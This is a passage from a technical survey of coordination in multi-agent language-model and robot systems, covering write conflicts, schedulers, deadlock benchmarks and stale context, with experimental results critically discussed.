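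Merging works for additions to a list and for increments, where the order doesn't matter, but not for design decisions that exclude each other. *S-Bus* gives the example of one agent choosing PostgreSQL as a project's database while another chooses DynamoDB, and no merge can preserve both choices. Rejection fits hard limits better, since a harness can refuse a purchase that would exceed a shared budget.

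### An error that separate write areas don't prevent

All the rules in the table apply when two agents write to the same thing, so a common precaution is to give each agent its own files to write. Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure that this precaution would not have prevented.

Their two agents worked on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across many machines. Each program runs from an "image", a packaged version of its code. A faulty update had left three services, called geo, profile and reservation, on a wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, which is a trial copy that will later receive a small share of the users' traffic, and to give it the same image as geo. The run went as follows:

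1. At the start, A lists the services and finds the three with the wrong image.
2. After 4.5 seconds, B reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. After 6.1 seconds, B creates the canary with that image. The canary isn't on A's list, because it didn't exist when A looked.
4. After 8.2 seconds, A restores the correct image on the three services.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the wrong image. It had no running copies yet, so nothing would fail until the next release sent it traffic. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found that the canary was a fourth faulty service.

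A only changed existing services and B only created a new one, so the two agents never wrote to the same object. The conflict came from what they had read. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A in any equivalent serial order. But A listed the services before B added one, so A must also come before B. Both can't be true, so no equivalent serial order exists. The same reasoning explains the lost increment, where each agent read the counter before the other wrote to it.

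Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every read was accurate and every write was reasonable when it happened. That seems a little too strong. A's final check listed the new canary, but A decided it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. But a system that relies on such suspicion needs every agent to recheck everything at the end, and another agent can still make a change after the check.

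### Why locks and restarts suit slow agents badly

Databases solved this problem decades ago, mainly in two ways. Under two-phase locking, a participant takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and keeps the locks until it finishes. Under optimistic concurrency control, each participant works without locks and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When a participant finishes, the system checks whether another has changed the data it read. If so, the system discards the work and the participant starts again.

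Both methods guarantee serializability, but they suit language-model agents badly. A database transaction typically takes milliseconds, while an agent may think for minutes while holding its locks. Agents also read far more than they need, searching whole code repositories or listing every service on a cluster. This creates many locks under the first method and many reasons to restart under the second. A restart discards all the tokens the agent has used. A private buffer is often impossible, because an agent that repairs a live cluster has to see the effect of one change before it can choose the next.

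The counter shows how easily locks get stuck. Both agents read the file and take shared locks, which is allowed. Agent 1 then needs an exclusive lock to write, but agent 2's shared lock blocks it. Agent 2 waits for agent 1 in the same way. This is a deadlock, and the system has to pick a victim, undo its work and restart it. (The lock in the table above avoids this by letting only one agent read in the first place.)

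Lyu and colleagues ran the canary task under each method.

| Method | Time in seconds | Canary's image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 | Correct |
| Optimistic control with restart | 63.7 | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | Correct |

Locking led to a deadlock after about 16 seconds, and B had to do everything again. Under optimistic control, each of A's three repairs invalidated something B had read, because B had begun by inspecting the whole cluster. B threw away about 32 seconds of work, although only one field of its canary was wrong.

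### How CoAgent resolves conflicts

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, relies on the agent to find that one wrong field. When one agent changes something another has read, the harness notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and what to fix. In the canary run, B received a notice that geo's image had changed, reread it and corrected the canary with a single command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's write.

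Notifying agents of each other's changes isn't enough to resolve conflicts. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent has to set x to half of y while another has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. Each then learns that the other's number has changed and corrects its own to 2, then to 1, and so on without end. If the agents had acted one after the other, in either order, they would have stopped after two writes.

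CoAgent therefore fixes an order of the agents before they start. The agents still run at the same time, but the harness makes the result match that order with three rules:

- Reads: an agent sees the writes of agents before it in the order and doesn't see those of agents after it.
- Writes: a write takes effect at once. If an agent later in the order has already written to the same object, the harness undoes that write, applies the earlier agent's write, and then reapplies the later one. If the later write simply replaces the whole value, the harness only has to record the earlier write.
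- Notices: when an agent writes to something that an agent later in the order has already read, the later agent gets a notice with the new value. Notices never go the other way, so the halving agents can't chase each other.

This gives 2 for the counter when agent 1 is first in the order, whichever agent writes first. If agent 1 writes first, agent 2 learns that the file now holds 1 and writes 2. If agent 2 has already written 1 and stopped, agent 1's write triggers a notice that wakes agent 2, which then corrects its number to 2.

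For the undo step to work, every tool that writes must first save what it needs to reverse the action. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first makes a copy of it. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reversed, so the harness holds them back until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the outcome is serializable in the fixed order, under three assumptions. The first is that each agent would succeed if it ran alone. The second is that each agent acts only through tools that declare what they read and write, and takes in every notice before its next action. The third is that an agent that gets a notice correctly judges whether its plan depends on the changed value, and repairs exactly the actions that depended on it. Locking doesn't need the third assumption, because a lock works whatever the model decides. CoAgent's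 guarantee is therefore weaker than it first appears, and how much weaker depends on the model's judgement.

The test used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, on ten pairs of tasks. Five pairs involved simulated office work and five involved repairs to live services. Each pair ran ten times under every method.

| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
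| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control with restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Within 5% of serial correctness |

Locking and restarts made the results far more reliable than no coordination, but they used up nearly all the time that running in parallel should have saved. CoAgent kept most of those time savings. In five of its hundred trials, an agent received the notice and wrongly judged that it didn't matter. With so few trials, the true rate of this error on these tasks could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

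The experiment measures what happens once agents interfere with each other. The original tasks never competed for the same objects, so Lyu and colleagues wrote the second task of each pair by hand to produce a conflict. The 13% is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary teams fail, but the choice of rule clearly made a very large difference in these conflicts.

CoAgent also requires every tool to declare what it touches. A general command line doesn't do this, so agents can't use one directly. A separate agent, which may read the system but not change it, builds suitable tools on request. In a test on 71 repair tasks with the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agent solved 63 with these tools and 45 with an ordinary command line. Only one agent worked on each repair, so the test didn't cover conflicts, but it shows that restricting agents to these tools needn't reduce the number of tasks they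 solve.

### Checking versions at every write

Other systems use a simpler rule, closer to the version check on the counter. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system for teams of coding agents that gives every file a version number. STORM accepts an agent's write only if every file the agent has read is still at the version it read. Otherwise the agent gets the current content, a list of what changed, and a short reservation on the file, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

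Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with a team of agents that each edited a separate copy of the code and merged their changes at the end. Their main evaluation uses 16 Python libraries; the benchmark's designers removed the code from each, leaving the tests in place. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed per library.

| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
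| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

STORM beat separate copies with all three models, but it beat the single agent with only one. If every test counts equally, so that large libraries dominate, STORM comes first with all three. The teams also had more steps. The single agent got 100 steps, while a team had up to four engineers with 80 steps each per task and a manager with another 50.

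The version check may not explain most of STORM's advantage. STORM also asks agents to leave a short comment above each block they write, explaining its purpose to the others. Without these comments, the Sonnet team's average fell from 82.5 to 70.9, and its share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%. The team that worked in separate copies and merged at the end scored 63.8 and 24.6%. So on this test the comments seem to have added more than all the other differences between STORM and merging at the end.

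The manager in STORM already tries to give engineers separate files. With four engineers, 91% of the tasks covered a single file, yet half of them still showed signs of depending on other tasks. Version checks can't catch every such dependency, because two agents may make incompatible assumptions about code that neither has changed since the other read it. Because STORM tracks whole files, it also rejects some harmless writes when two agents are working on different functions in the same file. And an agent can bypass the check by editing files from the command line.

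The software in *S-Bus* applies a similar check to shared text documents. It infers what each agent has read by logging every document the agent requests, with its version, and rejects a write if any of those documents has changed since. But agents also rely on documents they fetched in earlier steps and still have in their context. Only 26.1% of the documents that influenced a step were requested in that step. The log also includes earlier requests, but by the paper's estimate it still covers less than 70% of what the agents used.

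Neither system would reliably have prevented the canary error. When B created the canary, geo's image hadn't changed since B read it, so B's write would have passed the check. When A repaired the three services, no other agent had changed them, so A's writes would have passed too. A check at each write can't detect that something the agent relied on will change two seconds later. The check would have helped only if B had written again after the repair, or if the system had treated A's list of services as an object with its own version. *S-Bus* states that it doesn't cover the second case. The two database methods catch the error because they protect an agent's reads until its whole task finishes.

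How often the check matters depends on how closely the agents' work is connected. In one *S-Bus* experiment, four agents designed the four parts of a data pipeline, and each part depended on the others. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated version of another part. With it on, none of 638 did, as the rule guarantees. The check rejected roughly 15 writes per run, and the agents recovered by reading again. When 16 agents wrote to one document, 85.6% of attempts failed. If failures were independent, an agent with five attempts would succeed about 54% of the time (1 − 0.856⁵), and it would need 20 attempts to reach 95%.

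Reducing outdated writes didn't improve the agents' work. In an experiment where each agent had its own document, a language-model judge found all the results coherent, whether or not the agents had worked from outdated information. When all the agents wrote to the same document, the judge found contradictions in 85.6% of results under last write wins and in 100% under the version check. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including contradictory ones, while last write wins had discarded some. *S-Bus* concludes that agents who write one document together should take turns.

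## The case for stating who acts when

*S-Bus* recommends that agents writing one document together take turns, but there are several other ways to decide who acts when. The choice matters because agents that do well under one schedule can fail under another, even if the actions and the conflict rule stay the same.

### Kinds of scheduler

Schedulers differ mainly in what they let an agent assume about how far the others have got.

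| Scheduler | Who acts | What an agent may assume about each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous | Everyone, in every step | It has taken exactly as many steps |
| Fixed turns | One agent at a time, in rotation | It has acted exactly once since this agent's last turn |
| Random order | Everyone once per round, in a new order each time | It has acted zero, one or two times since this agent's last turn |
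| Barrier | Everyone at its own speed, but nobody starts step k+1 until all have finished step k | It has finished every earlier step, and may be anywhere in the current one |
| Asynchronous | Anyone, at any time | Nothing about its speed or progress |
| Adversarial but fair | Whichever agent an opponent picks | It will act again eventually |

Xu and Liu (2026) use a barrier in *Systematic Multi-Agent Vision-and-Language Navigation*. A language model gives each robot in a team a navigation instruction and issues new instructions only when every robot has finished with its last one. By contrast, language-model agents that work freely on shared files are asynchronous.

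The last row describes a standard of proof. Theorists imagine that an opponent controls the timing and ask whether the agents still succeed. The opponent could always win by never running one of the agents, so theorists require fairness. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a paper on mobile robots, requires every robot to look, compute and move infinitely often. *A Taxonomy of Daemons in Self-Stabilization* (Dubois and Tixeuil, 2011) distinguishes several strengths of fairness. A weakly fair scheduler must eventually run any agent that stays able to act, and a strongly fair one must also eventually run any agent that keeps losing and regaining that ability. A weakly fair scheduler may therefore never run an agent that is waiting for a lock that other agents keep taking and releasing.

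Whether two robots can meet may depend on when each one moves. Suppose each sees where the other is, remembers nothing, and always reaches the point it heads for. If both go to the midpoint at the same time, they meet in one step, but if they take turns, each move only halves the distance and they never meet. If each robot instead goes to the other's position, they meet on the first move when they take turns, but swap places forever when they move simultaneously. *Rendezvous under Variable Disorientation* (Wada, Masuzawa and Sudo, 2026) lists the problem as impossible for robots without memory or signals if the scheduler may run either robot or both in each round.

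### Counting the orders

If n agents each take k steps, and only one step happens at a time, the number of possible orders is

(n·k)! / (k!)ⁿ

The steps of two agents that take three steps each can interleave in 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 ways. With three agents taking three steps each, there are 9!/(3!)³ = 1,680 ways, and with two agents taking ten steps each, there are 184,756.

In the counter example, each agent has three steps: read, write and stop. The file ends at 2 only if one agent writes before the other reads, which happens in 8 of the 20 possible orders. With three agents, the file reaches 3 in only 168 of 1,680 orders. These shares aren't probabilities, because the orders aren't equally likely. Two agents that start together and think for a minute between reading and writing will almost always lose an increment, but they almost never will if one starts an hour later. So a team can pass many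 test runs because its agents happened to start at different times.

A stricter scheduler allows fewer orders, but all of them can give the wrong result. A barrier after every step cuts the 20 orders to 8, since only the order within each of the three steps can still vary. In all eight, both agents read 0 before either writes, so the file ends at 1. Fixed turns of one step each allow only one order, which loses an increment for the same reason. Turns help with the counter only if each turn lasts from an agent's read to its write, so "the agents take turns" is an incomplete description without the length of a turn.

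### When an action takes effect

The order in which agents decide is separate from when their actions take effect. For example, in the face-down card game that Terry and colleagues use as a comparison, players choose their cards in turn, but all the cards take effect together.

Now suppose agent 2 starts one step late and a barrier separates the steps:

1. Agent 1 reads 0.
2. Agent 1 writes 1, and agent 2 reads.
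3. Agent 2 writes the number it read plus one.

The harness might take a snapshot of the file at the start of each step and answer every read from it. Agent 2 then reads 0 in step 2, and the file ends at 1. Suppose instead that writes become visible immediately. If agent 1's write arrives before agent 2's read within step 2, agent 2 reads 1 and the file ends at 2; otherwise the file ends at 1. The agents and the barrier are the same in every case. The snapshot makes the run repeatable, but agents always see each other's work one step late.

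Researchers who study mobile robots divide each robot's cycle into looking, computing and moving, and ask which parts another robot can observe half-finished. Under the strictest rule in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, no robot may look between the moment another robot looks and the moment that robot finishes moving. Under full asynchrony, the robots' cycles can overlap in any way, and *Universal Systems of Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2016) points out that a robot may move based on an obsolete observation. A language-model agent has a similar cycle, in which the harness builds its context, the model generates text, and a tool call executes. The robot models usually treat computing as instantaneous, but it is often the longest part of a language-model agent's cycle, so the agent's observation has much more time to go out of date before it acts.

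### Two simulators with a hidden order

In 2020, Terry and colleagues reported two cases in which widely used training environments treated agents as acting simultaneously, although the code ran steps in a particular order.

In Pursuit, eight pursuers chase 30 evaders on a grid, and each pursuer that helps surround an evader earns a reward of 5. The program originally moved the pursuers, then moved the evaders at random, then checked for captures. Pursuers could therefore surround an evader and earn nothing because it moved away before the check. Terry and colleagues swapped two lines of code so that the program assigned rewards before the evaders moved. Agents trained with the Ape-X DQN algorithm then earned 22% more reward on average, and those trained with PPO earned 16% more. Terry and colleagues attribute this to a less random reward, which is easier to learn from. But if they scored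 each version by its own rule, some of the gain may come from the scoring itself, because the same chase would earn more when evaders can't escape before the check.

The original order in Pursuit isn't necessarily a bug, since a designer might want evaders that move second. The other environment, Cleanup, did have a bug. Its agents collect apples, which grow only if someone cleans the river. The cleaning action fires a beam up to five tiles ahead, with a parallel beam on either side. Each beam passes over clean tiles and stops at the first dirty one, which it cleans.

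Suppose two river tiles are dirty, one near and one far. Agent A's beams can reach only the near tile, while agent B's can reach the far tile if the near one is clean. Both agents choose to clean in the same step. If A comes first in the program's list, A cleans the near tile and B cleans the far one. If B comes first, B cleans the near tile, A has nothing to clean, and the far tile stays dirty. The agents' positions and actions are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on their order in the list. The programmers had the code pick an agent at random in the more obvious conflict, when two agents want the same square, but they missed this one, and it went unnoticed for years.

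The two cases support the practical complaint that designers make mistakes about timing when nothing requires them to write it down. They don't show a gap in the mathematics, since a joint transition function can represent both orders. Terry and colleagues left the search for other such errors to later work, so we can't tell from these two cases how common the problem is. Their remedy is to run agents one at a time and give each a fresh observation before it acts. B would then know that the near tile was already clean. Being early or late in the list would still be an advantage, but the agents and the programmer could see it. Terry and colleagues say that deliberately delaying what all agents observe would also remove the discrepancy, in environments where such a delay makes sense.

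### Actions of different length

So far we have assumed that every action takes one step. Real actions take different amounts of time, so if all agents must finish before any can start its next action, everyone waits for the slowest. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) argues that this waiting is inefficient and sometimes impossible, since a robot may have trouble staying in place until the others finish.

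The usual answer is the macro-action Dec-POMDP, which *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Amato and colleagues. A macro-action has three parts:

- I, an initiation set, which contains the histories after which the agent may start it.
- π, a low-level policy, which chooses the ordinary actions while it runs.
- β, a termination function, which gives the probability that it stops, depending on what the agent has done and seen.

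When an agent's macro-action ends, the agent receives a new high-level observation and picks another macro-action. The transition function has to include time, and *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes it as P(s′, τ | s, m), where m is the joint macro-action and τ is the number of steps until any agent finishes its macro-action.

Suppose agent 1 runs a set of tests that takes 40 seconds, and agent 2 makes edits that take 10 seconds each. With a barrier, agent 2 makes one edit and waits 30 seconds. With macro-actions, agent 2 chooses a new action after 10, 20 and 30 seconds and completes four edits while the tests run. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* (2015) develops a related model in which the planner uses estimates of how long each action will take.

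Ordinary Dec-POMDPs assume that all actions take the same time, but a countdown in the state can represent a slow action. *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net* (2019) therefore goes too far when it calls them inapplicable to real robots because of that assumption. Macro-actions are still far more convenient, and they reduce the number of decisions a planner has to consider. Researchers continue to build on the macro-action model. For example, *ToMacVF* (2025) trains teams whose members finish their actions at different times.

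Macro-actions specify when each agent chooses, but other details have to be specified in the underlying Dec-POMDP. In the example, agent 2 changes files while agent 1 is testing them. The three parts of a macro-action don't determine whether the tests run on the old files, the new ones or a mixture.

### Deadlock

When agents can hold one resource while waiting for another, whether they ever finish can depend on when each one acts. The standard example is the dining philosophers, a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same moment, no forks are left, and they wait for ever unless someone puts one down.

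In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the puzzle to language models. Each philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait, and a philosopher with two forks ate automatically. In one version, the philosophers acted simultaneously, and if two reached for the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. In the other, they took turns in a fixed order, and each saw the result of the previous philosopher's move before acting. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in deadlock with five philosophers who couldn't communicate, based on 20 or 30 episodes per figure.

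| Model | Simultaneous | Fixed turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 0 |
| Random legal actions | 13 | 0 |

Random players did better than every model in the simultaneous version, though GPT-5.2's result is too close to theirs to tell apart. Five copies of one model tend to reason alike and all reach for the same side, which random players rarely do.

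Claude's 60% deadlock rate with turns has a different cause. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count an episode as a deadlock if it runs out of time, and Claude's philosophers often waited or reached for forks they couldn't get, while nobody put a fork down. Gemini never deadlocked in 30 episodes when taking turns, but Claude did in 12 of 20, so the paper's conclusion that the protocol decides the outcome, and not the model's capability, looks overstated.

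The improvement in the other models probably comes from each philosopher seeing the current state of the table before it chooses, not from turns alone. If the philosophers chose in turn but saw only a snapshot from before the round, the game would be equivalent to the simultaneous one. When four philosophers have each taken their left fork, the fifth can leave the remaining fork for its neighbour, who can then eat, but only if it notices that its own right fork is gone. Philosophers that always take the left fork and never release it will still deadlock when they take turns, one round later.

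In a second experiment, taking turns clearly wasn't enough to prevent deadlock. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used newer models, shuffled the order of turns in every round, and counted only a true circular wait as a deadlock. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Unlike in the first experiment, eating was a separate action and an episode lasted only five rounds, so these figures don't show whether models have improved.

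Agents can avoid deadlock without getting anything done. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate. It still earned an average reward of 0.83, close to the best model's 0.87, because the reward formula gave a full point for ending without deadlock.

A simple remedy in concurrent programming is to number the forks and have every philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher who holds one fork and waits for another is then always waiting for a higher-numbered one. Deadlock would require a circle of waiting philosophers, which is impossible because the fork numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they began. This argument doesn't depend on the order of turns, so the remedy prevents deadlock under every schedule.

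*DPBench* tested a similar rule on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. A paragraph in the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This reduced deadlocks in the simultaneous version from 90% to none in 20 episodes. An instruction to wait a random time before reaching for a fork also eliminated them, but the philosophers ate less than half as much. Increasing the number of philosophers from five to ten, with the original prompt, cut deadlocks to 10%, because ten philosophers are less likely to all get stuck at once.

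A harness can also detect deadlocks while the agents run. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a list of actions for each agent, which can include steps that wait until another agent reaches a stated point or until something in the environment meets a condition. For the counter, agent 2's list would be "wait until agent 1 has written, read, write, stop", so the counter would end at 2 however fast the agents run. The harness draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for. If the arrows form a circle, none of those agents can proceed, and the harness requests a new plan. Waits for the environment add no arrows, so this check would miss an agent that waits for a pot of soup no agent is going to fill.

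You et al. tested the system in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with unexpected events such as dropped items. On one layout it completed 93% of tasks, against 72% for the best earlier method based on language models. An untrained version reached 88%. In the larger game Honor of Kings, the untrained version was barely ahead of the best rival with the same underlying model (72% against 69%), and training raised it to 86%. The ablations vary the training and the rule for when to replan but keep the wait steps, so it's unclear how much the explicit schedule contributed.

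### Should a good policy depend on the schedule at all?

The objection that this detail is unnecessary, because well-designed agents should succeed under any schedule, has theoretical support. *Arbitrary Pattern Formation on Infinite Regular Tessellation Graphs* (2020) explains that a protocol that works for asynchronous robots also works for simultaneous ones, because an asynchronous scheduler can produce simultaneous runs. Dubois and Tixeuil likewise advise designing for the strongest adversarial scheduler.

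The goal is realistic in some cases, where the tools or a rule make the order irrelevant and nobody has to predict the agents' timing. If the counter had a tool that added one in a single step, the file would reach 2 in all 20 orders. A version check would also work, as long as agents whose writes fail keep trying and the scheduler is fair. Numbered forks prevent deadlock in any order.

Coping with less predictable timing often takes extra memory or signals. Wada and colleagues give each of two robots a coloured light that only the other can see. Two colours are enough if the robots start by moving together and may later switch permanently to taking turns. Four are enough if neither robot may look while the other is between starting to compute and finishing its move, and six are enough under full asynchrony. These results assume that the robots always reach their destination and that their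 unit of distance stays fixed. If an opponent can change a robot's unit at every look, no number of colours is enough under full asynchrony.

Some tasks inherently depend on timing. Two agents that must lift a table together can't succeed if the scheduler never lets them lift in the same step. They need a barrier, or a wait step, that rules out such schedules.

A protocol that isn't robust in general can still be reliable under certain schedules, so a claim of robustness also has to name the schedules it covers. Allowing fewer schedules doesn't simply mean requiring more synchrony. In one of Dubois and Tixeuil's examples, each computer in a network has to pick a colour different from its neighbours', and any computer whose colour clashes switches to the first free one. This works if neighbours never act at the same time. But if all the computers start white and act together, they all turn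 black, then white, and so on for ever. In another example, tokens move around a ring at random and merge when they meet. If all the computers act together, eventually only one token is left. But if the scheduler moves two tokens alternately, it can keep them apart for ever.

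## The case for stating who sees what

A scheduler determines when an agent acts, but not what the agent knows by then. Two harnesses can run the counter on the same schedule and differ only in whether agent 2 is notified when agent 1 writes. That difference can determine whether the file ends at 1 or 2.

### The visibility relation

A designer can state visibility as a set of triples (i, x, t), each of which means that agent i can see item x at step t. An item can be:

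- a part of the state, such as the number in the file
- another agent's action, such as a write, or a read that may lead to one
- a message
- another agent's existence

In the counter example, agent 2 can see the number at the steps when it calls read. No triple lets it see agent 1's reads or writes, or that agent 1 exists. A harness that sends notices adds triples, so if agent 1 writes at step t, agent 2 can see that write from step t+1. The existence of other agents is easy to overlook, but an agent that believes it is alone has good reason to trust an old read.

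The relation limits the observation function Z. Let Zᵢ be the part of Z that gives the probabilities of agent i's own observation. If two situations differ only in things agent i can't see, Zᵢ must be the same in both:

Zᵢ(o | s, a, s′) = Zᵢ(o | u, b, u′)

whenever agent i can see the same items, with the same values, in (s, a, s′) and (u, b, u′). Here a and b are joint actions. For example, if agent 2 spends a step thinking and gets no notices, its observation must have the same probabilities whether agent 1 writes 1, writes 5 or does nothing.

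### Private and public observations

We can know what each agent sees without knowing whether the agents know what the others see. Suppose a harness sends both agents a notice whenever the file changes. In one version, both notices always arrive at once. In another, each arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The observation sets O₁ and O₂ are the same in both versions. But in the first version, an agent that gets the notice knows the other has it too, while in the second it can be only 90% sure.

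A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) call information public if every agent receives it in a way that makes it obvious they all did, such as hearing it said aloud in a group or seeing a card placed face up. They use a lift from the airport as an example of facts that are known but are not common knowledge. A traveller may know that a friend would gladly come, and the friend may know that the traveller would like that, but the traveller should probably still take a taxi unless they have talked about it.

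Their model, the factored-observation stochastic game, splits what agent i observes into a private part and a public part that everyone receives:

Oᵢ = (O_priv(i), O_pub)

In a factored game, each agent can tell the public part of its observation from the private part. A POSG is the special case in which the public part is always empty and every agent acts at every step. A modeller can turn any factored game into a POSG by moving the public part into each agent's private observation. The agents keep the same information and the same choices, so the two models are formally equivalent. But anyone who wants to reason about public information in the POSG must first recover the split, for example by checking in Z that agent 2 gets the notice whenever agent 1 does.

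Extensive-form games, the trees of moves that game theorists traditionally use, lose more information. Such a tree groups the points that the player about to move can't tell apart, but omits what the other players know then. Kovařík and colleagues show that two games with different public information can have the same tree, so it is not possible in general to recover that information from the tree. In one hand of poker, the best existing attempt to recover it finds five public states where a player would expect twelve.

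The split into private and public also misses information that only some agents share. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so in a three-player game, the first player's hand is public to the other two. Kovařík and colleagues suggest a separate observation for each group of agents in such cases, and four agents can form 15 groups.

Public information makes planning easier because each agent needs to consider only the situations consistent with that information and knows that the others will do the same. Programs for poker and Hanabi use this to break large games into smaller ones. Teams with a shared reward can use the model too. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that the common-reward version can represent any finite Dec-POMDP.

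Real systems may not be able to provide what the model assumes. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that practical distributed systems can't, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge, which is the difficulty behind the coordinated-attack problem. They also define weaker versions that such systems often can attain. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition that applies in changing settings where common knowledge as traditionally defined never arises. A designer who calls a notice public is therefore making an assumption about how it is delivered. A harness that runs all agents in lockstep can put the notice into every context before the next step. Asynchronous agents each see the notice only when the harness next builds their context, and they may not know when the others see it.

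### The communication matrix

Visibility can also be probabilistic. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an n × n communication matrix C to the Dec-POMDP. Its entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation in a given step. For two agents, if the rows of C are (1, 0.9) and (0, 1), agent 1 receives agent 2's observation 90% of the time, and agent 2 never receives agent 1's. If C is the identity matrix, each agent has only its own observations, as in an ordinary Dec-POMDP. If every entry is 1, the result is the MPOMDP that Amato and Oliehoek study.

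The matrix covers observations, but not other agents' actions or existence. It also leaves out whether links fail together. If each agent receives the other's observation with probability 0.9, both observations arrive 90% of the time when the links fail together, but 81% when they fail independently. An agent that receives an observation knows that the other agent did too only if the links fail together.

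In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) consider agents that don't know the matrix in advance. When a link drops, a trained predictor fills in the missing observation from earlier ones. They trained it to concentrate on moves that had turned out better than the agents' average, and compared it with an ordinary predictor on five simulated tasks. The two did about equally well where the ordinary one already worked adequately. Where heavy communication loss made the ordinary one collapse, the new one raised average returns by more than 20%. Prediction can work here because a teammate's position depends largely on where it was a moment ago, but it can't reveal a fact that nothing in the earlier observations points to.

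### Stale reads

An ideal agent would update its beliefs to allow for the chance that another agent has changed the counter since the last read. Language-model agents often keep relying on the old number, as agent 2 did when the increment was lost.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define this formally. Let oᵢ be what an agent got when it read a resource R at step i. At a later step j:

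oᵢ is stale ⇔ oᵢ is still in the context, and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In one example, a coding agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the configuration file. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent relies on the old threshold in its context and says shipping isn't free.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, defines a related error in which one agent reads an item and another writes to it while the first is still generating. Khan contrasts this with hardware, whose consistency models assume that operations take a limited time and that the items they read are known in advance. Database theory assumes that a lock or a snapshot protects what a transaction has read. Usually, none of these assumptions holds for language-model agents.

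Old values also stay in the context because, as Lyu and colleagues explain, harnesses only add text at the end so that the system can reuse its computation for everything before it. Editing an old tool result would probably mean repeating much of that computation.

Liu, Fang and Qian tested several remedies on 40 questions that require facts from more than one document. They altered a relevant sentence, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. The table shows how many final answers matched the restored text. When no sentence was altered, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

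| What the harness does | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the old text in place | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Adds an alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Makes the agent look at the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Repairs or removes the old text (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alerts helped mainly when the agent acted on them. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Concord, Liu and colleagues' system, replaces the old text itself if the change is small; otherwise it removes the text and makes the agent reread the file. It also used 46% fewer tokens than the third method. The perfect scores come from a favourable setting, though, since Concord monitored only one editing tool and every change went through it.

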